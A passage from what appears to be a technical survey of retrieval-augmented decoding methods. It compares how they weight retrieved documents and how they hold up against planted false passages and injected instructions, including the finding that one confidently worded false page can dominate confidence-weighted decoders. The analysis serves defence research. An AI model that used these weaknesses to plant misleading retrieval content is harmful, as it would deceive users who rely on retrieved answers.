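Most of the 2.3-point gain on ordinary passages may reflect differences in wording, since the gain was 0.3 points when scored by a judge model that accepted paraphrases. String matching also suits short answers copied from a text, and Lee and colleagues extended it only to single sentences. A summary, or an answer that combines several documents, would need a different check.

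They also tried other ways of choosing which answers to repair, replacing the same number of answers with each method. On NQ-Swap, string matching flagged 99.5% of the answers that repeated the original, unaltered fact. The model's confidence, its judgment of whether the passage supported the answer, and a separate entailment model (one trained to judge whether a text implies a statement) each flagged only about 55%. String matching therefore detects answers that depart from the passage very well, but on NQ-Swap the answers it flags for replacement are the true ones.

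## Decoding from each document separately

The decoders above mostly treat the retrieved text as a single block, although a search usually returns several documents of mixed quality. Contrasting the model's predictions with and without the whole block strengthens the influence of good and bad documents alike. Another group of methods runs the model once per document and combines the predictions at every token.

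Let $p_i$ be the next-token prediction when the prompt holds only the question, document $i$ and the answer so far. The simplest combination is a weighted average:

$$q(y) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(y), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The system adds the chosen token to every prompt so all runs continue the same answer. *CONCORD* (2026) uses this formula to answer questions from documents that must stay on separate devices.

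Separate runs also protect against distractors. In a joined prompt, each token's attention weights add up to 1, so attention to a distractor leaves less for the right document. In separate runs, the documents don't compete for attention, and a distractor can affect the answer only through its own prediction and the weight on it. The order of the documents also stops mattering, because their predictions are summed. In joined prompts, order can matter a lot. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) found that accuracy on questions that need two documents depended on where in the prompt those documents were, while the distance between them typically changed it by 3% or less.

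The hard part is then choosing how much weight to give each document. With equal weights, a document that contains the answer contributes only a twentieth of the total if the other nineteen are distractors.

### Weights from the retriever

Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, wanted to use more documents than would fit in a prompt at the time. They took the weights from the retriever's similarity scores $s_i$, which are cosines between the embeddings of the question and the document:

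$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so these weights are nearly equal. If the best of ten documents has a similarity of 0.9 and the other nine have 0.6, the best one gets a weight of 0.13 and the others get just under 0.10 each.

With Codex, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, and ten Wikipedia documents per question, REPLUG scored 44.7 on NQ and 76.8 on TriviaQA, compared with 40.6 and 73.6 for Codex alone. An earlier system that joined ten documents in one prompt had already reached 44.2 and 76.0, so most of the gain came from having documents, and reading them separately added less than a point. Averaging over random documents made GPT-3 Curie worse at predicting text, so the gain did not come from averaging itself.

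In *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering*, Kim, Ko and colleagues (2026) use retriever scores to weight documents when answering questions about images. Their method, RMCD, gives low-scoring documents negative weights so that the decoder moves away from their predictions. With the 38-billion-parameter InternVL 2.5, RMCD scored 22.9 on InfoSeek and 41.4 on the single-step questions of Encyclopedic-VQA, compared with 22.3 and 40.9 for a prompt that joined the documents. It also raised another system's score on OK-VQA from 62.1 to 63.1.

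### Weights from entropy

A retriever measures whether a document resembles the question, which a distractor does too. Qiu, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, instead weight each document by how certain the model is when reading it. Their method, LeEns (low-entropy ensemble), recomputes the weights at every token from the entropy $H_i$ of each prediction:

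$$\log q(y) = \sum_i w_i \log p_i(y) + \text{constant}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-H_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how much more weight low-entropy predictions get. A very large $T$ gives every document the same weight. Qiu and colleagues found that small values worked best, and used 0.25 for Llama 3 8B and 0.1 for the other three models. The formula averages logarithms, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities together, but averaging the probabilities themselves worked about as well.

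Their hardest test gave the model one Wikipedia paragraph with the answer among 9 or 19 distractors. The distractors were the paragraphs without the answer that the retriever, Contriever, ranked as most relevant to the question. In a joined prompt, accuracy fell sharply when the right paragraph was neither first nor last. LeEns gives the same result wherever the right paragraph appears, and it was more accurate than the joined prompt for almost every position. REPLUG did no better than equal weights. Contriever scored the right paragraph above a distractor only about 57% of the time, so its scores were of little use. This test is difficult for Contriever, though, because the distractors were chosen for ranking highly with it. The model's entropy at the first answer token was generally lower with the right paragraph than with a distractor.

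The differences were smaller with ordinary search results. The table shows the average change in exact match relative to a joined prompt, over four question sets and 5, 10 or 20 documents.

| Weights | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −9.4 | −8.9 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| REPLUG | −1.6 | −1.3 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
| LeEns | +2.5 | +1.7 | +4.3 | +1.0 |

Reading each document separately therefore does not improve results by itself, and it makes them worse when the documents are poorly weighted. An extension called CLeHe, which adds a contrast between layers of the model, helped Llama 2 much more than the two newer models.

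LeEns also has some losses that are not visible in its averages. With Llama 3 8B and 20 documents, it scored 49.5 on NQ, compared with 52.3 for the joined prompt, though it gained about a point on TriviaQA. One possible reason is that low entropy can come from the model's memory rather than the document. If a document is irrelevant, the model may still give a memorized answer with high confidence, and LeEns then gives that run a high weight. This helps when the memorized answer is right, as it often is for trivia questions.

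### Why confidence alone is dangerous

The success of LeEns in the distractor test and its main weakness follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose that one document leaves the model with an entropy of 0.2 and another with 0.9, using natural logarithms. An entropy of 0.2 is typical of a prediction that gives one token 95%, and 0.9 of a prediction split 60, 30 and 10 between three tokens. At $T = 0.1$, the ratio of the two weights is

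$$e^{(0.9-0.2)/0.1} = e^{7} \approx 1{,}100$$

LeEns finds one good document among twenty by giving more weight to documents with low entropy. If the low-entropy document contains the answer and the other nineteen are distractors with an entropy of 0.9, the document with the answer gets 98% of the weight.

Now suppose that the low-entropy document states a falsehood bluntly, while nine others support the truth in vaguer language that leaves the model with an entropy of 0.9. The false document gets 99.2% of the weight. At the temperature of 0.25 used for Llama 3 8B, it outweighs each true document by about 16 to 1 and still gets 65% of the total, compared with 10% under equal weighting.

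ACD has the same weakness with a single persuasive passage, but the risk grows with the number of documents. One planted page is enough to cause the failure, and adding accurate pages barely reduces its weight. Qiu and colleagues tested only irrelevant distractors, so their results don't measure this risk. Bounded voting avoids the problem by limiting how much any one document counts.

### PCED: switching documents between tokens

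Averaging works poorly for questions whose answer draws on several documents. Suppose the question is which government position was later held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One document names Shirley Temple as the actress, and another gives her position as US Chief of Protocol. Only one of them is useful at any given token, and averaging dilutes the prediction from that document with the prediction from the other.

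Corallo and Papotti (2026), in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, therefore let a single document determine each token. Their method, PCED, gives every token $y$ a score for every document $i$:

$$s_i(y) = (1+\alpha)\,z_i(y) - \alpha\,z_{mem}(y) + \gamma \log r_i$$

The first two terms are CAD applied to one document, with logits $z_i$ from the run on that document and $z_{mem}$ from the run without documents. PCED sets the contrast strength α at the first token, as AdaCAD does, and then keeps it fixed. The last term penalizes documents with low relevance $r_i$, which ranges from 0 to 1. This relevance is the harmonic mean of the retriever's score and a re-ranker's, so it is low if either score is low. PCED then outputs the token with the highest score across all documents.

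At the standard setting of γ = 2.5, a document with a relevance of 0.3 starts 2.7 points behind one with a relevance of 0.9, and its best token must make up that difference to be chosen.

In the Shirley Temple example, the document about the film can supply her name. PCED adds the name to the answer in every run, so the run with her biography can continue from "Shirley Temple" and supply the position. Corallo and Papotti show this happening on a HotpotQA question, where the model first follows a document with the linking name and then switches to another for the final answer. The documents share information only through the text of the answer, so if the model tries to state the position without first giving her name, the run with the biography has no retrieved text indicating that Temple is the woman in question.

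The main test used 90 retrieved documents per question. The table compares PCED with joining all 90 in one prompt.

| Question set | Mistral Nemo, joined | Mistral Nemo, PCED | Llama 3.1 8B, joined | Llama 3.1 8B, PCED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 76 | 81 | 79 | 85 |
| HotpotQA | 64 | 66 | 66 | 64 |
| Musique | 28 | 34 | 16 | 21 |
| QAMPARI | 74 | 71 | 86 | 76 |
| QUEST | 19 | 54 | 44 | 40 |

The whole-number scores suggest sets of about 100 questions, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. PCED did clearly better on NQ, where one document usually suffices, and on Musique, which requires several. On QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers spread over many documents, it scored 10 points lower with Llama. With Mistral, summarizing each document and then answering from the summaries scored 85 on QAMPARI, far above both.

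In the Llama version, removing the relevance term lowered the score from 64 to 46 on HotpotQA and from 85 to 52 on NQ. Removing the contrast instead lowered it to 53 on HotpotQA and 70 on NQ. Replacing the maximum with a weighted average lowered HotpotQA to 56 but raised NQ to 87, which fits the idea that switching between documents matters mainly when the answer needs several of them. Multiplying the predictions lowered HotpotQA to 46. With multiplication, a single document can block the right token by giving it almost no probability.

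The relevance term also explains why PCED copes well with irrelevant text. Its scores on NQ and HotpotQA barely changed when the number of documents rose from 8 to 128. But Corallo and Papotti didn't test it on false documents, and it has little protection against them. A page an attacker writes for the question will have high relevance, and under the maximum rule one such page can determine a token whatever the other documents contain. That token is then added to every run, so even the runs with accurate documents have to continue a false answer.

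Another weakness of PCED is that it compares raw logits between runs. Adding the same number to all of a run's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, but could change which document PCED follows. Training doesn't ensure that logit levels are comparable between runs.

PCED is also fast, because a system can process each document in advance and store the intermediate results, known as a key-value cache. In one test, this cut the wait for the first token from 25.5 seconds to 0.14. But the caches need a lot of storage, with 1,222 short passages taking up 11 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 8B.

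### DVD and DCCD: contrasting one document with another

*DVD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from the joined prompt and adds two contrasts. The first is between the joined prompt and no documents, as in CAD. The second is between the predictions from individual documents, which DVD selects by entropy, so like LeEns it is vulnerable to text that makes the model confident.

Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, add a check on the document itself. Before decoding, their method, DCCD, shows the model each document with the question and asks whether it contains enough information to answer, yes or no. The document-level score is the share of the probability that goes to "yes":

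$$d_i = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

The token-level score $c_i$ measures how sharp the prediction from document $i$ is at the current step. DCCD takes the ten highest logits and converts each to an evidence value $a_v = \log(1+e^{z_v}) + 1$. With $S$ as the sum of these values, the score is

$$c_i = 1 - \frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_v \frac{a_v}{S}\left[\psi(S+1) - \psi(a_v+1)\right]$$

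Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large inputs. The sum is the expected entropy when the evidence values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible predictions. The value of $c_i$ should be near 1 for a sharp prediction and near 0 for an even one.

DCCD adds the two scores, $s_i = d_i + c_i$. At each token, it picks the document with the highest total and the one with the lowest, and uses the gap between them as the strength of a contrast:

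$$z = z_{all} + (s_{best} - s_{worst})\,(z_{best} - z_{worst})$$

The logits $z_{all}$ come from the joined prompt.

Suppose the question is "What food-waste reduction rate did Lee's Market achieve in Q2 2024?" and the right answer is 8%, but a false document says 15%. The joined prompt slightly favours "15", with log-odds of −0.5 for "8" over "15". The best document is the correct one, with a total of 0.95 and log-odds of +3. The worst is an irrelevant one, with a total of 0.05 and log-odds of 0. The new log-odds are −0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.2, which gives "8" a probability of 90%. But if the false document has log-odds of −3 and a total of 0.96, only 0.01 higher than the correct document's, it becomes the best document and the probability of "8" falls to 4%.

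Such near-ties are likely because the yes-or-no question tests only whether a document contains enough information to answer. A false document passes if it states a rate for Lee's Market in that quarter. The check can screen out irrelevant documents but can't directly detect false ones.

### DRQA: private facts with false and outdated rivals

The Lee's Market question comes from DRQA, a benchmark that Li and colleagues built to test how models choose between documents. It has 568 questions about invented facts from companies' internal records. Models cannot have memorized the answers, and every model scored zero without documents. Most of the decoders in earlier sections depend on the model's memory to resist a false passage, and on DRQA that memory cannot help.

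Each question comes with five documents: one correct, one false, one outdated and two irrelevant. A larger version has ten, with two false, two outdated and five irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the false documents with slight hedges, such as "pretty sure" in a chat message or "preliminary findings" in a report. The outdated documents are dated six months to three years before the correct one but give their figures as current, so only the date shows that they are old.

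A judge model marked each answer. These are the percentages correct.

| Decoder | Qwen3.5 2B, 5 documents | Qwen3.5 9B, 5 documents | Phi-3 medium 14B, 5 documents | Qwen3.5 9B, 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, joined prompt | 11.4 | 17.8 | 15.0 | 10.6 |
| CAD, α = 0.2 | 10.9 | 17.8 | 15.5 | 10.2 |
| AdaCAD | 10.9 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 10.7 |
| CoCoA | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| DVD | 12.7 | 16.9 | 12.9 | 10.9 |
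| DCCD | 16.7 | 21.5 | 20.3 | 13.0 |

DCCD is the only decoder that clearly improved results on all three models. Contrasting with the model's memory helps little here, because the documents conflict with each other and the model has no answer in memory. On four ordinary question sets, where fewer documents contradict each other, DCCD gained less than a point with Qwen3.5 9B and five documents.

The scores are still very low. Three of the five documents contain an answer, so a system that picked one of these at random and copied its answer accurately would score about 33%, while DCCD scores 21.5%. The scoring method may explain part of the shortfall, because it uses only the first sentence of each reply and requires numbers and dates to match the reference in detail.

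The scoring rule may also favour DCCD. In one example, the question was how an employee, Jason Wong, had responded to a simulated phishing incident in March 2025. The answers from ordinary decoding, CAD, AdaCAD, DVD and CoCoA all began with a statement that the documents disagreed, and the judge marked them wrong. DCCD's answer, that he had worked with the IT helpdesk to contain the threat, was right. Some of DCCD's gain could therefore come from making the model commit to an answer, and a user might prefer to hear about the disagreement.

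The ablation supports this. Li and colleagues changed how DCCD picks its best and worst documents, using Qwen3.5 2B.

| How DCCD picks the documents | 5 documents | 10 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| Document-level score only | 16.9 | 11.9 |
| Token-level score only | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| At random | 12.9 | 8.5 |

Even a random choice did slightly better than ordinary decoding, which scored 11.4 and 7.4. Contrasting documents therefore seems to help a little, regardless of what the contrast favours. Most of the remaining gain comes from the document-level score. Dropping the token-level score changed the results by about one question out of 568.

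The token-level score on its own did worse than random choice. This is direct evidence that, as the LeEns arithmetic suggests, picking the document that makes the model most confident can be worse than ignoring confidence when misleading documents are present.

The formula may explain why the token-level score adds so little. Evidence values grow roughly linearly with the logits, whereas probabilities grow exponentially. Suppose the top logit is 25 and the next nine are all 15. Softmax over these ten gives the top token a probability above 99.9%, yet $c_i$ is only 0.017. If all ten logits are 25, so that the model has no preference, $c_i$ is 0.007. With logits of this size, the token-level score varies by about 0.01, while the document-level score can range from 0 to 1. The token-level score would then matter only when two documents have nearly equal document-level scores, as a correct document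 and a false one often will.

### What separate reading loses

Some questions require comparing facts from different documents. If one document gives a company's founding date and another gives its rival's, neither run has enough information to determine which company is older. A model can solve this by writing out both dates before answering, because both dates then appear in every run. Benchmarks that ask for a short answer leave little room for writing out these intermediate facts.

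Scoring documents one at a time has the same problem. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) illustrates it with the Shirley Temple question. The question names the film, so the document about the film looks relevant, but the title of the biography that contains the answer doesn't appear in the question. A retriever would probably rank the biography lower, and PCED's relevance term would then penalize it. DCCD's check doesn't help either, because neither document is sufficient without the other.

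Separating the documents only partly can also lower performance. Yang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *APE*, studied systems that process documents separately but let the question and answer draw on all of them at once. With Llama 2 7B, this lowered performance with retrieved documents by an average of 4.9%, even with more documents than the joined prompt could hold. The loss was 49% on tasks the model had to learn from worked examples in the prompt. APE adjusts the attention weights to compensate, and Yang and colleagues report that it keeps 98% of the joined prompt's performance with retrieved documents. In Corallo and Papotti's test with 90 documents, however, APE scored 27 on HotpotQA with Mistral Nemo, compared with 64 for the joined prompt and 66 for PCED. The correction evidently does not work for every model and prompt length.

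For misleading text, the most serious loss is the ability to compare dates across documents. An outdated document in DRQA is recognizable only because another document has a later date, and a run on a single document has no other date to compare. LeEns and PCED therefore cannot compare dates unless the dates appear in the answer. DVD and DCCD can compare them in the joined prompt, but there the order of the documents matters again and distractors compete for attention.

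## Combining documents with a guarantee against planted passages

When a decoder weights documents by the model's confidence, one page that bluntly states a false claim can outweigh nine accurate ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a defence that also runs the model on each passage separately but caps how much any one passage can add to the total. For some questions, this cap is enough to prove that the answer will stay correct whatever an attacker writes.

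### What the attacker can do

The search returns $k$ passages, usually ten in the experiments, and the attacker controls $k'$ of them, usually one. The attacker can write anything in those passages and place them at any rank, and knows the defence, its settings, the model's weights and the user's question. The main results assume that planted passages displace the lowest-ranked clean ones. A stronger attacker can overwrite any $k'$ passages, including the highest-ranked ones.

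If planted passages outnumber the clean ones that contain the answer, no method that relies on the passages alone can recover the answer. Xiang and colleagues therefore address only questions where the useful clean passages are in the majority. They don't use a passage's rank or date as evidence, because an attacker can fake both.

Testing known attacks cannot establish safety against an attacker who can plant any text, because someone may later find a better attack. The guarantee has to cover every possible text, including true but misleading ones.

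### Secure decoding step by step

The version of RobustRAG that works during decoding is called secure decoding aggregation:

1. Prompt the model with each passage separately, and tell it to reply "I don't know" if the passage contains nothing relevant.
2. Drop every passage for which that reply has a probability of 99% or more.
3. For each candidate token, add up its probabilities across the remaining passages.
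4. If the top token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a threshold η, output the top token.
5. Otherwise, output the token the model would choose without any passages.
6. Add the chosen token to every prompt and return to step 3.

With $p_i$ as the prediction from passage $i$, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ as the two tokens with the highest totals, steps 3 to 5 are

$$S(y) = \sum_i p_i(y), \qquad \text{output} = \begin{cases} y_1 & \text{if } S(y_1) - S(y_2) > \eta \\ \arg\max_y\, p_{mem}(y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

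For short answers, η is 0, so the model's memory is used only to break exact ties. The method is then an equal-weight sum, which did badly in earlier tests because distractors diluted the right document. Step 2 reduces that problem by removing many distractors before the count. For biographies a few sentences long, η is 1 or 4. In a long text, the model can often predict the next word from the words before it, without using a passage.

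### Why the probabilities are added

A probability cannot exceed 1, so a planted passage adds between 0 and 1 to any token's total. Suppose the question is which mountain is highest, and nine clean passages give "Everest" a total of 6.0 and "Fuji" 1.5. The worst possible planted passage adds 1 to "Fuji" and nothing to "Everest", so "Everest" still wins, 6.0 to 2.5.

Multiplying the probabilities would remove this protection. For each clean passage in the example, the model gives "Everest" an average probability of 0.67 and "Fuji" 0.17, a ratio of 4 to 1. Over nine passages, the ratios multiply to $4^9$, or about 262,000 to 1 in favour of "Everest". A single planted passage reverses the result if it leads the model to give "Fuji" a probability of nearly 1 and "Everest" one in ten million, and language models often assign probabilities that small.

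Weighting the passages by entropy would also remove the cap.

### From one token to a certified answer

Let $A$ and $B$ be the two highest totals from the clean passages alone. The lead $A - B$ determines what the attacker can achieve at that token:

- If the lead is above $\eta + k'$, the decoder always outputs the top token.
- If it is at most $\eta + k'$ but above $|\eta - k'|$, the output is either the top token or the no-context token. The attacker may be able to influence which, but cannot introduce a third.
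- If it is at most $\eta - k'$, the decoder always outputs the no-context token.
- In all other cases, the attacker may be able to choose the token, and certification fails.

Now suppose the clean passages are less decisive and give "Everest" 3.6 and "Fuji" 3.0. A planted passage can raise "Fuji" to 4.0. With η = 0, "Fuji" wins. With η = 1, its lead of 0.4 is less than η, so the decoder outputs the token the model would choose from memory. The table shows the possible outputs with one planted passage.

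| Lead from the clean passages | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Top token | Top token | Top token or no-context token |
| 0.6 | Attacker may choose | Top token or no-context token | No-context token |

A higher threshold gives the attacker less control, but it also makes the decoder ignore the passages more often, which helps only if the model can answer well from memory.

Each token affects all later predictions, so certification has to follow every possible continuation. Wherever two tokens are possible, it extends the partial answer with each one separately and recomputes the clean passages' predictions for both versions. Three successive forks can produce up to eight complete answers. The guaranteed score is the lowest score among them, or zero if certification fails at any token on any branch. With η = 0 there are no forks, so a short answer is certified only if each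 of its tokens leads by more than $k'$.

Certified accuracy is the share of test questions for which every answer the system could give contains the right one. Researchers need to know the right answer and which passages are clean to compute it, so they measure it in advance on a test set. A user who asks a new question gets no guarantee about the reply.

### Voting with keywords

RobustRAG's other version, keyword aggregation, doesn't use the probabilities, so it works with models that return only text. The model writes an answer from each passage, and a program extracts keywords from the answers. The program counts how many answers contain each keyword, so repeating a word within one answer doesn't raise its count. The model then answers the question again from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any passages. This step discards most of the detail in a long answer. It also leaves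 the model to fill the gaps from memory, which is why *EcoSafeRAG* (2025) uses only the decoding version as a baseline.

### Measured guarantees

Xiang and colleagues used ten Google results per question and certified robustness against one planted passage. They tested on 100 questions each from NQ and RealtimeQA, which asks about recent news, and on 50 biographies, which a language model scored from 0 to 100. The table shows results for Mistral 7B. The planted passage contained either false information or instructions for the model, and attack success is the share of replies that contained the attacker's text.

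| Test | Version | Clean | Certified | Attack success, false passage | Attack success, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | Secure decoding | 62.0 | 37.0 | 11% | 5% |
| RealtimeQA | Keywords | 71.0 | 38.0 | 15% | 15% |
| NQ | Secure decoding | 62.0 | 29.0 | 7% | 7% |
| NQ | Keywords | 61.0 | 26.0 | 12% | 11% |
| Biographies | Secure decoding, η = 1 | 71.2 | 45.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Biographies | Secure decoding, η = 4 | 63.4 | 51.2 | not tested | not tested |
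| Biographies | Keywords | 64.8 | 46.6 | 0% | 0% |

With an ordinary joined prompt, the false passage succeeded 80% of the time on RealtimeQA, 37% on NQ and 86% on biographies. The planted instructions succeeded 66%, 85% and 100% of the time on the same datasets. Both versions of RobustRAG stopped most of these attacks. Secure decoding scored 7 points below the joined prompt on clean RealtimeQA questions. Grouping passages in threes removed that loss but lowered certified accuracy, because one planted passage then contaminates its whole group.

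Accuracy under the tested attacks was much higher than certified accuracy. For secure decoding on RealtimeQA with a false passage, the figures were 56% and 37%. The certified figure assumes the worst passage anyone could write, and the tested attacks were weaker. The 45.6 for biographies is an estimate, not a guarantee, because some biographies had more than a thousand possible versions and the researchers scored a random 100 of those versions.

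Planted passages can't change a model's closed-book answers, which it gives without retrieved passages, so its ordinary closed-book score is also its certified score. Mistral 7B scored 8% closed-book on RealtimeQA, far below RobustRAG's 37% and 38%. But it scored 30% on NQ and 59.4 on biographies, slightly above the best certified figures in the table for those two tests. RobustRAG's advantage on those tests is its much better accuracy when nobody attacks.

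On a multiple-choice form of RealtimeQA, each passage contributes one vote for an option. Mistral 7B scored 81% on clean questions, and its certified accuracy was 71%. The guarantee is much stronger than for free-text answers because the method has to protect only one choice rather than every token.

Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 were also tested, but both are now old models, as is Mistral 7B. With Llama 2 7B, secure decoding had clean and certified accuracies of 61% and 31% on RealtimeQA and 53% and 36% on NQ. Keywords had 64% and 34% on RealtimeQA and 56% and 31% on NQ. GPT-3.5 was tested only with keywords, because secure decoding would have needed a separate paid request for every passage at every token. It had 56.4% and 37.8% on RealtimeQA and 54.2% and 37.0% on NQ. The proof holds for any model, but the size of the leads, and therefore the certified accuracy, does not carry over from these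 models to newer ones.

### Successors that select passages first

RobustRAG's successors mostly filter the passages and then let the model read the rest together, which suits long answers better. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer from each document alone and removes the documents that produce "I don't know". A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and answers from that set. If two sets tie for largest, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents, so it would choose the documents ranked 1, 2 and 3 over those ranked 1, 2 and 5.

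These are accuracies for GPT-4o mini with ten documents, one of which is planted and contains instructions for the model. A language model again scored the biographies from 0 to 100.

| Test | Method | No attack | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Joined prompt | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| NQ | RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| NQ | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
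| Biographies | Joined prompt | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies | RobustRAG, keywords | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG improves on RobustRAG by losing almost no performance when there is no attack. Its lead on biographies somewhat overstates the improvement, because the comparison leaves out secure decoding, the version of RobustRAG meant for long texts.

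The guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. Under it, the chosen set is probably free of planted documents if they make up no more than a fifth of the results and the contradiction checker makes few, independent errors. The probability approaches 1 as the number of documents grows, but the theorem gives no figure for ten. With nine clean documents and one planted, the theorem applies only if the checker wrongly flags fewer than about 6% of clean pairs as contradictory. If its error rate is close to that limit, it must also miss fewer than about 14% of the contradictions between clean and planted documents. The checker is right about 91% of the time on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, so these conditions may well not hold in practice.

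For larger searches, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs from 50 documents, with each document 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked above it, and apply the same procedure to the pairs. Accuracy on NQ holds up fairly well when the attacker controls the bottom 40% of the results, but the system seldom reads those 20 documents, which together account for only about 4% of the draws. An attacker who reaches the first position does more damage, lowering GPT-4o mini's accuracy on NQ from 68.6 to 60.8. Shen and colleagues disagree with RobustRAG about whether to trust rank, arguing that search engines have spent two decades making their top positions hard to manipulate.

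Two methods from 2026 look for outliers among numerical representations of the documents. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how each document shifts the internal state of a separate model, and discard documents whose shifts lie far from those of the majority. They prove that this removes every planted document if fewer than half of the documents are planted and the planted documents' shifts lie far enough from those of the clean ones. The second condition assumes much of what anyone proposing a defence would need to show, and they don't claim that every false document meets it. They also assume that the attacker has no access to the separate model, whereas RobustRAG allows for an attacker who knows everything about the system.

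*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible group of three from eight documents and chooses the group closest to the majority of the others. Its guarantee holds only if more than half of the groups contain no planted document. One planted document leaves 35 of 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20, so at these settings the guarantee covers only one planted document. The guarantee limits how far the combined representation can move, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is right. For Mistral 7B on NQ, the limit averages 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which is large enough to allow a very different text.

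In their tests, fewer attacks succeeded against PRA-RAG than against RobustRAG's keyword version, but PRA-RAG's answers were not always more accurate. With Mistral 7B on NQ, 1% of attacks succeeded against PRA-RAG and 9% against the keyword version, while accuracy under attack was 62% for PRA-RAG and 66% for the keyword version.

### When clean passages are scarce

With η = 0 and one planted passage, a token has to lead by more than 1, and a single passage can contribute at most 1. A fact that appears on only one retrieved page therefore cannot be certified unless the model also gives it some probability when reading the other pages. This prevents certification of answers to many questions about obscure facts. It also makes voting a poor fit for the tenant asking about her lease, because one authoritative document should count for more than nine general guides.

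The keyword version has a related gap. For short answers, a keyword is kept if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers or at least three of them, whichever is fewer. When five or fewer passages produce an answer, one appearance is enough, so a word that occurs only in the planted passage's answer is kept. The printed certification procedure checks only words from the clean answers, so it could certify an answer that the attacker can change.

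More clean text makes attacks harder even without a special decoder. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) added more correct texts to the collections behind several question sets. The success rate of one standard attack fell from 62% to 11% on NQ and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA, partly because the correct texts displaced planted ones in the search results. An attack designed to work with a single planted text still succeeded 50% of the time on NQ, down from 88%.

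### When no single passage has the answer

Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer. Questions like the one about Shirley Temple's government position need several passages, and ordinary retrieval often misses some of them. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) reports that ordinary retrieval found the complete chain of passages for only 7% of three-step questions from Musique. Even when the chain is complete, each link may appear in just one passage, so there is no majority to outweigh a planted one. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simple ones and defending each separately, but an error at an early step would misdirect the later searches.

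*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) retested an adapted keyword version with Llama 3 8B and five retrieved passages. On NQ, where one passage usually suffices, it reduced replies endorsing a single planted falsehood from 42 to 20 out of 100. On HotpotQA, which requires combining passages, it endorsed the falsehood in 38% of the cases that the judge model could classify, compared with 35 out of 100 replies with no defence, so the vote gave no visible protection. TrustRAG, which filters passages and has the model resolve conflicts but offers no guarantee, endorsed the falsehood in 11% of the same classified cases.

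The small number of passages may explain some of this failure. If the adapted version kept the original keyword threshold, every word from the planted passage met it. The defence can also do harm: on HotpotQA, it removed the attacker's answer from 15 replies but introduced it into 15 others.

### When the attacker controls several passages

Certified accuracy falls as the number of planted passages rises, and reaches zero when they make up half of the results. On the multiple-choice questions, where the guarantee is strongest, certified accuracy was above 50% with three planted passages out of ten. *TrustRAG* (2025) tested the keyword version on HotpotQA and found that accuracy fell from 54% with no planted passages to 51% when a fifth were planted, 41% when two fifths were, and 26% when all were. Even with a fifth planted, the attack succeeded 27% of the time.

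Overwriting a good passage is worse than adding a bad one, because it can take up to 1 from the top token's total and add up to 1 to the runner-up's, closing a lead of 2. Against one overwritten passage, secure decoding's certified accuracy with Mistral 7B fell from 37% to 23% on RealtimeQA and from 29% to 13% on NQ. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for poisoned training data, where a winning token needs a lead of at least $2k+1$ votes to survive $k$ changes to the data.

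The assumption that few passages are planted is most plausible for a search engine that ranks independent websites, and much less plausible for a wiki or shared folder that one person can fill. But one attacker can run several websites, and honest sites often copy each other, so ten copies of one mistaken news story would count as ten votes. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) therefore tries to keep planted documents out of the results at the retrieval stage. With search agents, a planted page can influence the next query, so having at most one planted passage in the first set of results does not limit how many appear in the second.

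## Using layers, attention heads and relevance scores inside the model

The decoders described so far work only on the probabilities that a model outputs. When the model's weights are open, a decoder can also read or change the calculation that produces those probabilities. The model is a stack of layers (Llama 2 7B has 32). It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to that vector. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, including the retrieved text, while feed-forward networks add much of what the model learned in training. After the last layer, a matrix $W$ turns the vector into logits.

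### Predictions from a middle layer

A decoder can also apply $W$ earlier. Since each layer adds to the same vector, the vector $h_l$ after a middle layer $l$ is often close enough to its final form to give a usable prediction:

$$p_l = \text{softmax}(W h_l)$$

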